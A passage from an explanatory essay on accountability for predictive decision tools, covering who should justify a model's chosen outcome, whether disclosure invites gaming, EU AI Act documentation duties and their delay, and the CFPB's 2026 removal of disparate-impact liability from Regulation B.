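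Asking years later why an outcome was chosen is a poor substitute for a record made at the time. Most experts in Anthropic's trial of AI advice justified their choices with the agent's arguments. A team that inherits an undocumented model could similarly give a sensible defence of its label that had nothing to do with why the label was chosen. The record is much more useful if the original team writes it before training the model.

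Kroll's other remedy, for when no record exists, is to measure what the system does. Like any audit of a proxy, this needs evidence about the intended outcome that is independent of the proxy. Such evidence is much easier to get for patients' health than for undetected crime.

Kroll's second step also assumes that the people who judge a system fit for a purpose are the ones who use it for that purpose. Wisconsin courts used COMPAS in sentencing, but the company's judgment that it was suitable for planning supervision did not extend to that use. The state allowed COMPAS to be used in sentencing, so the state should have to give the reasons for it.

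Even a complete record wouldn't guarantee that anyone is held to account. Kroll acknowledges that authorities may have the evidence they need and fail to act on it, much as New York City did with its hiring law.

### Who should have to prove what?

Wang and colleagues go further than Kroll, arguing that developers who can't justify a tool that makes predictions about individuals should not be allowed to use it. Developers win public acceptance for such tools by promising accuracy, fairness and efficiency, and Wang and colleagues consider the tools legitimate only if developers keep those promises. A gap between the target and the goal undermines the promise of accuracy and, if the gap differs by race, the promise of fairness.

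This gap is one of seven objections in the paper. The others include the effects of decisions on outcomes and the difficulty of challenging a result. The researchers examined eight tools, among them COMPAS, Upstart's lending model and the child-protection tool in Allegheny County, and found at least partial evidence that every objection applied to every tool. They think these problems come from the general method rather than from careless work on particular tools, so new tools will probably have them too. Campaigners now have to show that each tool does harm. The researchers would instead require developers to answer 27 questions about a tool before anyone uses it.

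The score of 56 out of 56 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers counted evidence about similar tools and their own reasoning as partial evidence, and chose the eight tools partly because the decisions were so important. But the case for moving the burden of proof to the developer doesn't depend on that score. The developer knows what the label is and which alternatives were available, and can get access to data that a defendant or a refused borrower will never see.

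The size of the burden should depend on the decision. Wang and colleagues would ask less of a travel agency that predicts who might want a holiday than of a court that decides whom to detain, because an unwanted advertisement does little harm and a defendant can't choose another court. For cases where no tool can meet the burden, they suggest alternatives such as written priorities or a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. A lottery might suit college places, but they doubt it would suit bail.

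Defenders of these tools reply that judges who decide without a score also rely on unstated proxies. They argue it is unfair to demand from developers a justification that nobody demands from judges.

The textbook chapter answers that algorithms should be compared with decision-making in organisations, since individuals rarely have full discretion over loans, jobs or university places. Their organisations have rules, and often a duty to give reasons and a way to appeal. The chapter quotes the law professor Katherine Strandburg, who says that such systems require reasons "precisely because human decision makers are inscrutable and prone to bias and error". If people are hard to understand, that is an argument for asking everyone, including the developers of algorithms, to give reasons.

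The reply is stronger when it rests on results. In a field experiment in child protection, Grimon and Mills (*Better Together?*, 2025) found that without an algorithm, Black, Hispanic, female and low-income children suffered more harm than other children. When caseworkers could use one, these gaps halved. Caseworkers in the area had investigated Black children far more often than other children with similar risk factors, and the tool reduced this extra scrutiny for Black children with low scores. Rittenhouse, in a paper accepted for publication in May 2026, found that the introduction of the Allegheny County tool narrowed the gap between Black and white children in investigations and in removals from home.

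These findings are good evidence that a tool with an imperfect outcome can still improve on what people do without it. They count against rejecting a tool just because its target and its goal differ. The burden of proof could still move to developers, who could meet it with evidence such as a field experiment that measures harm to children, though most tools have no comparable evidence.

### Would people game a disclosed outcome?

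Organisations often say that they can't reveal how they make decisions because people would game the system. The US tax authority does not disclose the scores that help it choose whom to audit. When the group Consumers Union asked several insurers for their scoring models, the insurers withheld them by claiming trade secrecy and arguing that disclosure would be bad for the public.

Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that this fear is justified only when four conditions hold together. The model must use inputs that are only loosely connected to what the decision-maker cares about. A person must be able to change those inputs, and must gain more from a better decision than she loses by changing them. She must know enough about how the model combines the inputs to make the right changes. The decision she gets must also be one she doesn't deserve.

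The last condition excludes much of what people do in response to a score. An applicant who learns that lenders look at late payments and starts paying on time has probably become a better risk. Applicants can't change some other inputs, such as height. If an employer prefers tall people for stacking shelves, a short applicant can still point out that the lower shelves need filling too.

The conditions apply differently to each thing an organisation might disclose.

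| What it discloses | What people could do with it |
|---|---|
| The outcome the model predicts | Ordinarily nothing to improve their own scores, but they can argue that it is the wrong outcome |
| A person's own data | Correct mistakes; faking the data is hard when it comes from someone else |
| The list of inputs | Change the ones that are cheap to change, without knowing how much each one matters |
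| The full formula | Work out which changes would help most, though this is difficult if the formula is complex |

A prisoner who learns that a parole model predicts rearrest can't change the choice of outcome, and she doesn't learn how to lower her score. Cofone and Strandburg therefore conclude that organisations should generally disclose the outcome their models predict, which is also one of the most useful things for the public to know.

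Disclosing the outcome a model predicts can sometimes help people game it. A borrower who knew that a lender counted only arrears of 90 days could pay on the 89th day and avoid being recorded as "bad". This wouldn't improve her existing score, but it would make the records less informative for the next model. The risk seems manageable, because VantageScore publishes its 90-day definition and lenders still use its scores. Disclosure is riskier when the people who produce the records have something to gain, as with police officers whose bosses judge them by recorded crime. However, these officers usually know the measure already.

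More controversially, Cofone and Strandburg argue that deception can sometimes correct a model's mistakes. Suppose a parole board wants to keep only violent people in prison, but its model predicts rearrest for any crime. A prisoner who is no danger to anyone but will probably be rearrested for drug possession hides her addiction and gets a lower score. The board then makes the decision it would have made if the model had predicted violent crime. This is a weak reason to tolerate lying, because violent prisoners can lie too, but a better reason to change the outcome the model predicts.

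Organisations also have their own reasons for secrecy. A weak proxy is easier to game than a strong one, so a vendor with a poor model has a real reason to fear gaming, which is also a convenient excuse for hiding the model's weakness. Some vendors keep the details even from the agencies that use their tools, so the agencies can't explain the choice of outcome to others. Courts have often accepted such secrecy. Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, criticises judges for too often denying defendants access to the source code of software that produced evidence against them. Source code matters when a defendant suspects a programming error, but to challenge the choice of outcome he would need only a plain description of the label and the reasons for choosing it.

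### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act comes close to requiring the record that Kroll wants. It sets duties for providers of "high-risk" systems, which include tools for assessing people's creditworthiness and many of those used in law enforcement. Article 10 requires these providers to state their assumptions about data, especially about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent". Annex IV requires technical documentation that explains the main design choices and describes "what the system is designed to optimise for". A provider whose model predicted arrests would therefore have to record that arrests were the target and what it assumed they measured.

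The Act doesn't say how closely a proxy has to match the intended outcome. The documentation goes to the authorities rather than to the people the system scores. Under Article 86, some of those people can ask the organisation using the system to explain the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. A lender could probably satisfy this with something like a US adverse-action notice, without defending its choice of outcome to predict.

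These duties for credit and law-enforcement tools do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment that took effect six days earlier. The delay covers systems for credit assessment, employment, education and law enforcement, among others, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new starting date is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The Act's ban on some predictions of individual crime is already in force.

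### Disparate impact in US lending

US law places no general duty on developers to record why they chose an outcome. The nearest equivalent has been *disparate impact*, a doctrine under which a practice can be unlawful because it disproportionately harms a protected group, even if nobody intended it to. Under the official commentary that long accompanied Regulation B, a lender could defend such a practice by showing that it met a legitimate business need. The defence failed if a practice less harmful to the group could reasonably have met that need equally well.

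That test could apply to the choice of outcome. Suppose a US lender, like the British company, turned away older applicants because it judged applicants by their risk of early default. A lawyer could argue that predicting long-run profit would have met the business need better and led the lender to accept more older people. The lender would then have to explain why it used early default.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, removed this test in a final rule published on 22 April 2026, which took effect on 21 July. HousingWire reports that the agency received roughly 64,500 comments and quotes its position that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act "does not authorize disparate-impact liability". *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, a critical account by the consumer-law organisation NCLC, says the regulation had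 referred to the test since 1977. It connects the change to an executive order of April 2025 that told federal agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement.

The CFPB had stopped using the doctrine before the rule took effect. In its spring 2026 report to Congress, it said it was looking instead for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Such evidence will rarely exist when the label is at fault. The developers of the hospital algorithm left race out and predicted cost accurately, and nothing in the published research suggests that they meant to disadvantage Black patients. An agency looking only for intent would be unlikely to act against a lender that made the same kind of mistake.

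Courts interpret the Act for themselves, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, says it is unclear whether they will agree with the CFPB. Other laws still allow disparate-impact claims. The Supreme Court accepted them in 2015 under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and Congress wrote the doctrine into federal employment law in 1991. As federal agencies withdraw, enforcement will depend more on people who sue on their own behalf. They would have to show that another outcome would have served the lender equally well, usually without having seen the lender's data.

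The changes to Regulation B summarised in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* don't affect the rules on adverse-action notices. Lenders still have to give refused applicants specific reasons, but don't have to say which outcome they predicted.
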